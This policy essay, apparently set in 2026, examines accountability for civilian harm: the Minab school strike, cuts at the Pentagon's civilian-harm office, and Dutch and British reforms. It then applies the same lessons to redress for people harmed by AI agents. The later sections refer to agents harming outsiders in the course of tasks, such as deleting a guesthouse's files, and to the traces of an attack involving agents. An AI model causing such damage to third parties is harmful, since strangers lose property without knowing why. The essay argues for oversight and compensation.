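On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, a missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. President Trump said Iran was responsible. Central Command received the findings of a military inquiry in April. According to Egypt Independent, an unnamed official told reporters that the delay since then reflected a need for further examination, because the failures involved several layers and went back years.

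Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that the inquiry had been almost finished for months and that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the findings until after the 3 November elections, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). On 20 October, Hegseth said the investigation was continuing and that the Pentagon would publish the results when the time came (RIA Novosti, 2026, *Хегсет*). As of August, when Thompson and colleagues wrote, no one had publicly offered amends to the families.

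Other families in Iran may have even less chance of an answer. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told senators that Minab was the only case of civilian casualties he knew of after more than 13,600 strikes, according to The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026). Airwars had recorded more than 300. In Iraq, by the coalition's official count, one in every 157 strikes killed civilians, and that figure was much too low. Even at that rate, 13,600 strikes would have produced about 87 deadly strikes. The campaigns differed, but probably not enough to explain a total of one.

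A senator asked Cooper about reported strikes on schools and hospitals, and he said there was no way to corroborate them. Five days later he told a House committee that he and his team had spent the weekend checking, and that only Minab matched an American strike. Central Command had one person left on its civilian-harm team and could hardly have interviewed witnesses to dozens of strikes in a weekend.

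### What is known about the cause

Cooper's testimony establishes that the Minab strike matched American munitions. There is also good evidence that the military used old information. The school's building was once part of a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard navy, and satellite images show it was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016, according to an analysis in Just Security. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reported that, according to officials familiar with the preliminary findings, outdated data had contributed to the strike, but investigators did not yet understand how it reached Central Command.

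Other explanations rest on unnamed sources or speculation. Three people told CNN that the military had bypassed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). CNN's sources also thought short-staffed civilian-harm teams had probably contributed. Some people suspected AI because Anthropic had supplied a model to the Pentagon, but Crootof notes that nobody had confirmed AI's involvement.

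The staff cuts may have removed someone who would have noticed the school. But if the failures went back years, they also went uncorrected while the programme was fully staffed.

Central Command had the Minab findings by April, so a shortage of investigators cannot explain the whole delay in publishing them. The cuts explain even less about the lack of amends. The Pentagon made no condolence payments in 2020 or 2022, before the cuts. According to the DoD Inspector General, it had also never replaced the interim rules that limit payments to people "friendly to the United States". Those rules might exclude families in Minab no matter who was in charge.

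### What protects the Dutch and British reforms

The Dutch defence ministry has worked since 2021 with academics and civil society groups on a roadmap for handling civilian harm. Thompson and colleagues list the reforms that followed: direct apologies, ways for people to report harm, regular publication of assessments, and a plan to discuss civilian harm with allies before joining future operations. The apology and offer of payment for the Mosul strike came in the same period.

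Thompson and colleagues mention no Dutch law that requires any of this. The pressure came from journalists who exposed the Hawija and Mosul strikes, members of parliament who kept asking about them, and families who brought a legal claim. The roadmap has stayed in place under several defence ministers, which is encouraging, but none of them wanted to abolish it. Outside groups can make it embarrassing to abolish such a system, but that did not stop the Pentagon.

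Britain is at an earlier stage. Its defence ministry commissioned a review in 2024 and gave a summary to Airwars and the rights group Ceasefire in April 2026. The reviewers concluded that investment in tracking, investigation and help after harm could reduce weaknesses, and recommended updating the old arrangements for amends. The ministry could decide not to act on these recommendations.

British courts have given some victims firmer protection. The ministry paid far more to Iraqis who could sue in England than it offered Afghans in goodwill payments. Parliament can weaken that protection, and in 2021 it generally barred courts from hearing injury claims from overseas operations brought after more than six years. But Parliament had to pass that law in public, whereas the Pentagon could leave a post empty without telling anyone.

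### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

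The safety teams could be as fragile as the Center. A company can form one in December and reassign its members in the spring. The auditors would help more if they had the right to see what they need and publish their findings. Pentagon officials refused to let the DoD Inspector General's evaluators watch a meeting of the steering committee or use its tracking tool. Colby also rejected the evaluators' recommendation to write a plan for complying with the law. The evaluators could at least publish these refusals, but a company might forbid its auditor from doing so. The standards due in January could prevent this by requiring companies to give auditors access, let them publish, and announce when they dismiss an auditor.

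The commitments Reuters describes would not require a company to tell or pay the people its agents harm. An auditor could easily check whether a company does so by sampling agent traces, looking for damage to outsiders, and asking whether anyone contacted the people affected.

The accord also relies on the government to hold companies to their promises, and the government may want something else from them. According to Crootof, Anthropic told the Pentagon that its model was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon then labelled the model a supply-chain risk. Crootof concludes that nobody should expect private companies to act as the safeguard.

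### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. METR was one of the two organisations that had studied the agents' transcripts from the Hugging Face attack. The three also wrote that they feared what OpenAI said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about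 safety.

The public accounts do not settle who is right. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, including unpatched security flaws. But even if it applied its rules fairly, it both wrote the rules on what staff could tell an outside evaluator and judged whether staff had broken them.

Neither side's reported account mentions people harmed by agents. The dispute still affects them, because employees who read agent traces may be the only people who know that a stranger has lost something. If those employees worry about their jobs, the stranger is less likely to find out. California's SB 53 protects some employees who warn officials or managers about catastrophic risks, but this protection would not cover telling a guesthouse about its deleted files.

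### Mandates and paper compliance

If these duties become compulsory, organizations may only appear to comply. Colby argued that the Pentagon was obeying the law because it had named a responsible official and the Center still had full-time staff. The DoD Inspector General replied that the official must also make sure the policy works, and that the law gives the Center specific tasks. Wes Bryant, who led the Center's work on harm assessments, says that 90 percent of the posts were cut. He told The Intercept that the Center had become "a shell on paper" with no budget or authority.

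Members of Congress have complained about this repeatedly. Representative Adam Smith told the Army secretary, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm," according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*. But the two laws assign duties to officials without giving harmed families a legal claim, so the families, who have the most reason to enforce the laws, cannot do so.

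Even an office that has lost most of its staff has some value. After the American attack on Venezuela in January 2026, Airwars tried to report civilian casualties to the responsible command and found that the command had no way to receive them. The Pentagon told Airwars to send the reports to the Center. The law also requires the defence secretary to publish an annual report on the Center, so the public can learn that its staff fell from 40 to nine. But an office that can receive complaints and not act on them can make it look as though somebody is dealing with the harm.

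A law for AI companies could reduce that danger by requiring results that outsiders can check. If it required only a "redress officer", a company could appoint one and give them nothing to do. If the company had to answer every report within 60 days and publish how many it received, accepted, refused and paid, outsiders would soon see from the figures if the officer was doing nothing. Companies could still send worthless answers on time, so an auditor would need to read some of them.

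Setting money aside for compensation helps only if someone outside the organisation can draw on it. The Pentagon often spent none of its annual allowance for condolence payments. The vaccine injury fund has operated under seven presidents. Its claimants can take their cases to court officers, so a health secretary who dislikes the programme cannot simply stop paying.

Crootof similarly argues that careless leaders would find it harder to undermine a right to compensation for civilians harmed in war. A right to claim against AI companies would have the same advantage, but victims would still need evidence. Agent traces belong to the company, which can delete them or choose what outsiders see. OpenAI, for example, limited its reviewers to one week in July. A law could require companies to give an independent custodian copies of traces that show harm to outsiders. The evidence a victim would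 need to sue would then survive even if a new chief executive closed the redress office.
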